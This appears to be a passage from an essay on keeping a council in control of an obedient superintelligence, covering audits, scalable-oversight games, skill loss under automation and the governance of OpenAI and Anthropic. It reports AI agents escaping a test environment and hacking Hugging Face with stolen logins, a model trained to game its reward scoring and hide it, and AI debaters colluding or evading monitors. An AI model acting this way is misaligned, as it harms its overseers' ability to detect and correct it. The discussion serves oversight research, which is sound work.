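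*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists what anyone needs to stay in control: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A thousand human auditors might sense and decide quite well and still lack that capacity.

If the superintelligence took 10 million actions a day and 1,000 auditors each checked 20 chosen at random, they would cover 0.2 percent of the total. That could be enough to catch common abuses. If one action in a thousand improperly favoured insiders, a day's sample would contain about 20 such actions. But a single order to alter the register of councillors would have only a 0.2 percent chance of being sampled, so the auditors would need to see every order of that type.

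An AI's good performance can make its auditors careless. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that more accurate AI makes errors rarer, and human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. Auditors also take shortcuts when they can't judge the substance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

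An obedient superintelligence could close this gap by explaining its work to the auditors in terms they understood. However, five corrupt councillors could order it to give answers that were true but useless. Instead of relying on the council's AI, the auditors would need one of comparable ability that took orders from someone else.

### How far a weaker AI can judge a stronger one

The auditors' AI might be somewhat weaker than the council's. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how such a gap affects oversight by having AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points below an opponent can expect to win one game in eleven.

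They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one. Every link has to hold, so a chain of five links that each independently hold 90 percent of the time will hold only 59 percent of the time. The table gives their estimates of how often such oversight would succeed when the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

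| Game | What the stronger side tries to do | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argue for an answer before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide its role in a party game about finding a killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from an AI company in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These games are poor imitations of a real audit. The hidden code changes were often obvious to humans, and a simulated escape is very different from a real one. The estimates also get worse as the stronger system improves. But the differences between the games are useful. In the debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing, probably because each had an opponent to expose its mistakes. In the code game, intelligence helped the attacker more than the inspector. The council's auditors would therefore do well to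 have two comparable AI systems debate before them, one for the council and one for its critics. The two systems should not share a commander, because Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Mathematical checking can narrow the gap further, because checking a proof is often easier than finding one. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested AI judges on records of deceptive behaviour by other AI agents. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents grew more capable. Judges that used formal verification, which tests whether a record satisfies precisely stated rules, stayed above 90 percent accuracy, and even a small judge did well against an agent about ten times its size. The result is promising for rules such as "no order takes effect with fewer than five votes". Formal verification would help much less with a rule against favouring insiders, since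 someone would first have to define a favour precisely.

Whoever controls the auditors' access can undo all of this. The council might own the computers that run the auditors' AI and keep postponing its upgrades, citing technical reasons each time. Under the Elo formula, two equal systems each win half the time. If the auditors' system fell 100 points behind, its chance of winning would drop to 36 percent. At 400 points behind it would be 9 percent, and at 800 points, 1 percent. The yearly audits would continue, and their reports might look as thorough as before. Olken's comment forms failed for a similar reason when village leaders could control who received them.

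### Looking for hidden objectives

Besides checking the councillors, the auditors would have to check that the superintelligence obeyed the whole council and had no secret loyalty to one member or engineer. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this kind of audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its training and to conceal this, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it.

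The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed. Four teams are too few to show how often such audits succeed, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal. A council with something to hide could agree to an audit but allow the auditors only to talk to the system.

Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI investigator working alone found the same hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when a second system pooled the findings of many investigators. Automation could make such audits cheap enough to run constantly. However, the researchers had planted the objective themselves, so they knew there was something to find. With a real system, a clean result could mean that it has no hidden objective or that the auditors missed it. A superintelligence would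 also be far harder to examine than these models.

The auditors' tools can be compromised too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a circular dependence that arises if AI systems help write the monitors and logs later used to oversee AI. A superintelligence would probably build better auditing tools than anyone else, so the council's auditors would be tempted to use its tools. They could reduce the danger by getting each tool from a separate supplier and keeping some older, simpler tools that people can check by hand.

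### What each safeguard costs in obedience

Every safeguard against the councillors requires the superintelligence to refuse them something. Three proposals differ in how much.

| Safeguard | Orders the superintelligence must refuse | Who gains power over the council | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs the commanders cannot alter | Acting off the record or changing an entry | Whoever may read the logs | Nobody can act on what the logs reveal |
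| Several auditors with rival sponsors | Misleading the auditors or cutting off their AI | The sponsors | The sponsors make a deal with the council |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Anything the law forbids | Whoever makes and interprets the law | The council does harm within the law |

Logs are the least expensive audit tool. A computer can give each entry a short code, or fingerprint, calculated from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint. Changing an entry later changes its fingerprint and every one after it, so outsiders who hold a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the tampering. They don't need to read the entries to do this, so the council could keep military secrets for some years without being able to rewrite them unnoticed. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type to expose wrongly issued security certificates.

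The method can detect changes to the log but not orders that were never logged, so the superintelligence would have to refuse any order that was not logged first. It would still obey every other order, so the five councillors could send the treatment to their friends, though they would leave proof. Rost divides accountability into transparency, answerability and the power to impose sanctions, and logs provide only transparency.

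Auditors with rival sponsors would end the council's monopoly. A legislature, a court and the citizens' assembly could each appoint auditors and give them a comparable AI. If each team had a 60 percent chance of finding a serious abuse, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only about 6 percent of the time. Three copies of the same AI would share many blind spots, so the teams would all miss it more often than that. Rivalry between the sponsors would also make collusion harder, since each could gain by exposing the others.

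But the sponsors would then have superintelligent systems too, and could use them for purposes other than auditing. The founders could restrict those systems to reading records and reporting, which would lower the risk of a sponsor seizing power but leave the auditors unable to stop any abuse they found. The council's own superintelligence could instead suspend any councillor whom two of the three sponsors voted to suspend. Rost argues that the power to shut an institution down must not require abilities that the people using it lack. Voting meets that condition, although the sponsors would still have to judge the evidence.

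In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". They want to keep the protection that human officials provide by refusing illegal orders.

The proposal gives up the most obedience, because the superintelligence would have to interpret the law many times a day. If it was too strict, it might refuse to requisition ships during a flood because the owners had not consented. If it was too lenient, it would carry out an illegal order that was well worded. The five councillors could legalise whatever they wanted if they made the law, so the relevant laws would have to come from somewhere else.

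A narrower version would have the superintelligence obey the council unless a named court ruled an order unlawful. It would then make few legal judgements of its own, and someone could appeal against a bad ruling. Court review would delay orders, though founders could limit this by letting urgent orders take effect at once if the superintelligence could reverse them later. But a court with this power would be part of the commanding body, and the council's friends would have a strong incentive to seek seats on it.

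## Experiments on skill loss when machines do the work

A court that reviews the council's orders needs judges who can tell a bad order from a good one. Auditors need the same judgement, and so do councillors who suspect that the secretary's summary left something out. People have usually learned it by doing the work themselves. If a superintelligence does all the work for generations, it is unclear how anyone would learn it.

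### What automation leaves for people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described an early version of this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever they cannot work out how to automate. That usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. An operator who spends his days watching a machine gets no practice at controlling the process, so he is poorly prepared to take over in an emergency.

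Even monitoring a machine is difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, highly motivated people could no longer keep their attention on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the owners installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, he cannot tell whether each decision is right, which is why Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task".

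She also reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that technology had since become faster and more reliable, but that the ironies remained.

The operators in Bainbridge's plants watched for machine failures. We assume that the superintelligence works and obeys, so councillors will never have to take over the controls. But they still have to notice if an order does not mean what they intended, or if the secretary has slipped something into it.

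It therefore helps to separate the skills of carrying out tasks, checking results and deciding what to want. If the council orders a new hospital, carrying out the task means designing and running it. Checking means finding out whether it treats patients well. Deciding what to want means choosing a hospital over a school and saying who should get treatment first. A councillor could probably do without the first skill, but not the third.

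### Carrying out tasks

Most experiments test whether people can still do a task after AI has helped them with it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school students in mathematics lessons. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only textbooks and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48 percent and the hint-giving version by 127 percent.

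The researchers then took the AI away and tested the students. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the textbook group, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The tutor's hints prevented most of the harm, but the large improvement in practice grades did not carry over to the test.

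*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect after a single short session. Participants solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then tried three more without it. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 percent of the final problems and the control group 74 percent. The gap was probably exaggerated, because people who could not do fractions could stay in the AI group by copying answers. In a second experiment, which used a separate entry test, the AI group solved 71 percent and the control group 77 percent.

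Most people with AI in the second experiment said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. The groups had started with similar scores, but participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people used AI more on logic puzzles when it was cheaper to ask, and that those who asked did worse once they lost access.

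Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found instead that access to AI improved learning. They asked 211 undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than those who could not on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading. But students who used AI mainly to write for them produced better essays only while they had it.

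Incentives may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance would affect their pay, while Liu and colleagues told participants that it would not. A councillor who expected to have a superintelligence for life would have even less reason to learn than people who were about to lose access to a chatbot.

Unlike students, experienced doctors already have a skill they could lose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared only the three months before the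 system arrived with the three months after, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors found more while using AI, but showed no significant gain or loss after they stopped.

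Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The council would be more like the Polish clinics, because it would never give up its superintelligence. But Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline while AI was in use. The doctors may have improved with experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

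### Checking results

The experiments provide less evidence about checking, but that evidence is more worrying. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average.

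Four of the programmers had the AI write all their code and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to find their mistakes or confirm that their code was right, averaged 24 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent. The groups are tiny, but the results suggest that people who rely on AI to check their work may learn even less than people who have it do the work for them.

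Airline pilots learn a skill thoroughly and then leave it to machines for years. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still fly the aircraft by hand, although few practised without any automation. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival and approach without a navigation error when the flight computer was off.

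The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 still followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When the airspeed readings failed, all but one slowed down until the stall warning went off.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so it cannot show how much of the skill loss was due to automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. This is consistent with the idea that following the machine's work preserves a skill, but also with some pilots simply being less attentive. Pilots best retained their skill at handling the controls, which is discouraging for a council because councillors would never need to do the equivalent.

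Bainbridge pointed out that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if a better method exists. The council could order its superintelligence to work this way on the most important matters, such as changes to the register of councillors. If the superintelligence worked this way on everything, it would lose most of its value.

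### Deciding what to want

None of these experiments measured whether people became worse at choosing goals, because the researchers chose the goals for them. The pilots had a route to follow, and the doctors knew they were looking for growths. Contractor and Reyes came closest by asking students, for example, to decide which obstacle to carbon capture was the most serious and to defend the choice. A week later, students who had been allowed AI wrote clearer and more relevant essays. But judging which obstacle is most serious is different from deciding whether to spend money on carbon capture or hospitals.

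Practical experience may help people choose goals by teaching them what side effects a goal can have. A councillor who had run a clinic would know that an order to cut waiting times could push doctors to rush appointments. One who had never worked anywhere might give the order and learn of the problem only if she asked the right question. The superintelligence could warn her in advance, so she might not need the experience, but she would still have to decide how much rushed care to accept in exchange for a shorter wait.

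In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20 percent of the final problems, compared with 11 percent in the control group, which suggests that they had become less willing to struggle with hard problems. In the second experiment, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Nobody has tested whether the effect extends to moral questions, but if it is real and does extend to them, councillors might accept the first reasonable answer the superintelligence offered about what they should want.

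### Commanders who never practised

The council's founders would have developed their judgement before the superintelligence existed. Someone who had just started work at 25 when it arrived could serve on the council until 85. After about sixty years, unless people lived much longer, no member would remember having to do anything difficult without it.

Carvalho suggests why later generations might not try to learn. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode matched the median competitor in programming contests, and its successor beat 85 percent of competitors. A high school student who reads about this is less likely to study programming. If enough students decide against it, the same AI could beat 95 percent of the next generation without having improved. Companies would then use AI for more of the work, which would discourage the generation after that.

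Carvalho thinks the loss would also spread in other ways. Senior scientists can supervise technical work because they once did it, so a person who skips the early training may never be able to judge the results. People also learn skills and habits such as patience from parents, neighbours and colleagues, who would have fewer to pass on. He presents this collapse as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and his argument is mostly theoretical.

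However, people still learn skills that machines have mastered when they want to beat one another. Millions study chess, decades after computers overtook the best players. Council seats would be far more valuable than chess titles, so candidates would work very hard at anything that helped them win a seat. The founders could use this motivation by making candidates pass difficult tests without AI.

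*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) offers some support for such tests. It followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs in their records that AI was doing the practice for them. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of this improved more slowly, but the same was not true of users on elite contest rosters. The contests may have selected people who used AI to learn rather than to avoid learning. But talented people may improve however they use AI, so the pattern does not show that a test would produce better councillors.

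A test would also help only if members could not exempt their relatives. Heirs who took over Danish companies or Indian constituencies did worse than other successors, even though they still had real work to do.

### Teaching by the superintelligence

A superintelligence might be a better teacher than any school. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, written hints from an early chatbot raised mathematics scores by 17 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for people who got no help. Hints from human tutors did slightly worse than the chatbot's, though the difference could have been due to chance. A far more capable system could give each future councillor lessons designed for her throughout her life.

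AI can also weaken teaching. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI tool to randomly chosen teachers in Turkish schools, most of whom used it to prepare lessons and exercises. Their students became slightly less motivated. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that students of the weaker teachers also got lower marks in their final exams. Older councillors might likewise pass on less of their own judgement if they let the superintelligence prepare everything they taught their successors.

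The bigger problem is that councillors might control their own tutor. The hint-giving tutor protected students because it withheld the answers and they could not order it to reveal them. A councillor could give that order if the charter let members direct their own training. The founders could avoid this by scheduling the training before the appointment, while the candidate has no authority over the superintelligence, but that would not maintain her skills during a long term in office.

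### Drills for rare emergencies

Regular practice could help prevent skill loss. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impossible. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) tested 57 pilots and found that their level of practice and training significantly affected how well they flew by hand.

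Drills can easily be too narrow. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who had practised with strange instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. According to slides from NASA, one reason may be that airlines practise each type of emergency with a single example, so pilots learn that example and not the general skill. A superintelligence could fix this by inventing a different emergency for every session. For instance, it could give councillors a proposed order containing a hidden favour, make them look for the favour without help, and then show them what they missed.

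Bainbridge noted that people can't practise for a specific problem nobody has imagined, although they can practise general ways of tackling problems. She also observed that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in. By that reasoning, the council would need more training than any operator in history, but it would also have the least motive to fund it, because nothing would ever seem to go wrong.

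### Whether good aims are enough

The best objection to worrying about lost skills is that someone who commands an obedient superintelligence needs only good aims. People who cannot repair a car can still decide where to drive. If councillors want everyone to benefit and the superintelligence does what they want, it hardly matters that they could not run a power station themselves.

This is convincing for carrying out tasks, but only partly for checking them. A councillor who can get honest answers from the superintelligence doesn't need to find errors herself. But if five corrupt members or the registrar cut her off from those answers, she would have to rely on her own ability to spot what they were doing. The last Merovingian kings may have had good aims even as they repeated the answers their mayors dictated.

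Councillors in the institution's third century will also have to work out good aims, because they will face choices the founders never considered. If they can no longer follow a long argument without help, they may in effect adopt whatever aims the superintelligence describes most persuasively. Even an obedient system could cause this unintentionally through the order in which it lists the options.

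### Minutes of exposure and centuries of command

The main studies cover very different amounts of time, and most cover very little.

| Study | Time with automation | Skill tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | About 13,000 flying hours on average | Flying by hand, navigating, diagnosing faults |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Up to three months | Finding growths |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 69 to 312 examinations per doctor | Finding growths |
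| Bastani and colleagues | Four 90-minute sessions | Solving mathematics problems |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Understanding code and finding errors |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Recalling and explaining a subject |
| Liu and colleagues | About 10 minutes | Solving fraction problems |

Short experiments make it fairly clear that people who let AI do the thinking often learn less, and that people who use it for explanations or hints often do not. They cannot show whether the loss grows, levels off or reverses over a lifetime. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined the results of many studies, found that a study's length made no significant difference to the effect of AI. That is mildly reassuring, but university courses are too short to settle the question.

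Small losses could matter a great deal if they accumulated. If each generation of councillors learned nine-tenths of what the previous one knew, the tenth generation would have only about 39 percent of the founders' knowledge. Shen and Tamkin planned their experiment to detect a large effect, so a trial like theirs could easily miss a loss of one-tenth in a single generation. But a generation that noticed its ignorance could stop the losses from accumulating by going back to the founders' records and practising until it recovered the skill, much as the Norwegian doctors seem to have kept theirs.

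That depends on someone noticing the loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data companies now collect mostly show people using skills they already have, and reveal little about whether the next generation is learning any. It does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, only that nobody can currently tell whether it is. For the same reason, the council could look productive for decades while its last experienced members retired.

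The founders could set a test before handing over any work, and have every later group of councillors take an equally difficult version without AI. The test could ask them to find a hidden favour in an order or explain what a plan would cost and whom it would hurt. An outside body would have to keep the questions secret and publish the scores, because councillors who did badly would want to abolish the test. If scores fell within the first few decades, some people who had learned without a superintelligence would still be alive to teach.

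## Observations of the bodies that govern frontier AI now

A handful of companies already decide how to train the most capable AI systems and who may use them. None commands a superintelligence, and their systems do not always obey. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

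The short histories of two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, can show how governance goes wrong but not how often. Most of the relevant events have both an innocent explanation and one that involves capture, and outsiders often lack the evidence to choose between them.

### The board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in the subsidiary but, as Silicon UK notes, had no direct say in its governance. Formally, the board's six directors had much the same authority over the company as the council of nine would have over its superintelligence.

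On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees were hoping to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors also wanted Altman back. Within five days OpenAI announced his return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Fortune (2024) describes these three as focused on the safety of human-level AI. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

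The board may simply have made a bad decision, and the people who knew the company best may have corrected it. According to OpenAI's published summary, a law firm's review found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The capture explanation is that people with money at stake overruled the one body that was supposed to ignore money. The full review might show whether the directors' complaints were true. The employees' letter can't settle the question because about nine in ten signed it, leaving too few non-signers to check whether employees with more shares were likelier to sign.

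Either way, the directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, because they needed the staff. If a superintelligence had taken the board's orders and done the employees' work, the board could probably have withstood 700 resignations. Stead and Hobbs similarly argue in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that company leaders have always relied on boards and senior executives, whom loyal AI systems could replace. A body that commanded a superintelligence could therefore remove a dangerous executive more easily than OpenAI's directors could, but nobody could reverse its decision if it removed an honest one.

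### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and to end the nonprofit's control of it. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control. Under the arrangement that took effect in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It owned about 26 percent of the company and could appoint and remove all the company's directors, while Microsoft owned about 27 percent. The arrangement also removed the cap on investors' returns.

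OpenAI needed enormous sums for computers, and investors were reluctant to provide them while their profits were capped. The Foundation also received shares worth about $130 billion for its charitable purpose. But the cap had reserved any vast profits for the public, and the people who gained from its removal were already funding the company.

A decision in which safety would cost the company a great deal would best test the Foundation's control. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board at the start, so they would in effect have to overrule themselves. The attorneys general obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. A state could go to court to enforce that commitment, but no outside official could do the same to a council that governed the world.

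### How Anthropic's trust fills its seats

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that its directors would answer to someone other than investors. The trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in the company. Trustees have the right to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority, and they receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment. Large enough supermajorities of shareholders can alter the trust without the trustees' consent.

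Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, in consultation with the company. By October 2026 only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained from the original group. Such fast turnover would protect well against capture if outsiders filled the seats, but people who choose their own successors can preserve the same outlook through any number of replacements, as the German socialists did when they nominated one another.

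*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. An ordinary explanation is that the trust and the company both want people who understand AI and government, and few people do. Still, a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy it, even without owning shares. It would help to know when Anthropic first raised the job with Cuéllar and what the trust decided between then and his departure. A rule that trustees must wait several years before joining the company would remove the doubt with little downside.

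The trust was also slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees may have been looking carefully for the right person, or they may not have been eager to have a working majority. Records of the search would help to show which, but the trust does not have to make public filings, and in early October its governing agreement was still secret. Outsiders might not know if the trustees had ever stopped Anthropic from doing something.

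### The trust after the flotation

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. It divides control among five classes of shares, according to *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October. Lichtenberg (2026) explains when some of them lapse or convert in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide | When it ends |
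|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | 49.9% of general shareholder votes | No set end |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general shareholder votes | When fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of board seats | No set end |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | Not specified here |
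| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |

Anthropic's trust elects most of the company's directors, and the founders control nearly everything else shareholders vote on, including the remaining board seats. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

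The founders' share may well protect the mission, because people who paid $83 a share will want profits, and seven founders who cannot lose a vote are free to disappoint them. It also makes the founders very hard to replace, as Michels would have expected of any organisation's leaders. We would learn more from a serious dispute than from the documents. If the trustees elected a director whom the founders opposed, and the founders accepted it, that would show that the trust has real power.

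Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders own about a tenth of the company. If they keep their pledges to give away 80 percent of their equity, they will own about 2 percent and still hold 50.1 percent of the general vote. By Olson's arithmetic, a decision that benefited them privately but cost shareholders $100 million would cost the founders roughly $10 million now, but only about $2 million after the donations. The pledges therefore weaken their financial motive not to waste other people's money, as well as their motive to put profit before safety.

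The founders' share expires once most of the founders are gone, which is sensible while people have ordinary lifespans. If medicine greatly extended their lives, three determined founders could keep the share in force for centuries. The founders of a body that commands a superintelligence would do better to set a fixed expiry date for any such share.

Suppliers are another possible source of influence. Broadcom provides Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares at the flotation. The purchase may simply be a good investment in a large customer. But a supplier with few votes can still have leverage over a company that cannot train its models without the supplier's equipment. Evidence of capture would have to go beyond a share purchase, such as minutes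 showing that Anthropic had changed a safety decision to suit a supplier.

### Evidence that only the reviewers saw

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and the company has let it read non-public material. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the section of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended heavily on non-public evidence. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

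Anthropic also decides how much of its reports the public may read. It gave METR its unredacted February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but removed some passages from the public version. METR (2026) covered the redactions in its review and thought the report presented its evidence clearly, with some exceptions. METR later published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, a subject where secrecy is especially tempting.

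Anthropic could have a sound reason to withhold evidence on that subject, because the evidence could show rivals how it speeds up its research, and a less careful rival might do harm with that knowledge. But Anthropic also sold shares to the public in the same year, which gave it commercial reasons to control what people read about it. METR was able to publish its criticisms of the February report on automating research, which is evidence against a cover-up.

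A government expert with no stake in the company could read the redacted passages and judge whether each would help a competitor. If many were embarrassing but of no use to one, self-protection would better explain the redactions. Anthropic could also promise to publish the passages after a few years, once the methods were out of date. Until then, readers have to trust METR's judgement, whereas in Gujarat a second engineer could repeat the auditor's measurements.

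A council with no rivals could not cite competition to justify secrecy, but it could still say that publication would help terrorists, and outsiders would find that claim just as hard to check.

### Three dismissals and a dissolved team

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for violating its policies on sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term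 interests. Chan reports that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but the company did not explain exactly what the three had done.

Both accounts could be sincere. A company with dangerous technical secrets needs rules about sharing them, and well-meaning people can break those rules. But if a company punishes staff for what they tell reviewers, reviewers will soon hear only what managers want them to hear. A court or another neutral party could probably settle much of the dispute by comparing the messages with the policy in force when the researchers sent them.

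Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI dismissed two other researchers for alleged leaking in 2024, and that both had spent time on safety work. Five such dismissals look like a pattern, but outsiders can't confirm one because they don't know how many engineers or salespeople lost their jobs for the same offence. The three researchers feared that the internal and external messages about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, which could happen even if OpenAI was entirely in the right.

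Two months earlier, OpenAI had reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) is an AI-generated summary in an incident database and does not represent the OECD's official views, so it is weak evidence that the team was dissolved and even weaker evidence of why.

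If the report is accurate, spreading the work around could be an improvement, because the engineers who build a model may notice a danger sooner than a separate office would. It could also leave nobody whose main job is to object. An observer could tell which has happened by checking who can delay a release, how many people still test for dangerous abilities, and whether their findings have ever delayed a product. An institution that commands a superintelligence could weaken its auditors in the same way, by moving their duties elsewhere without abolishing any of them.

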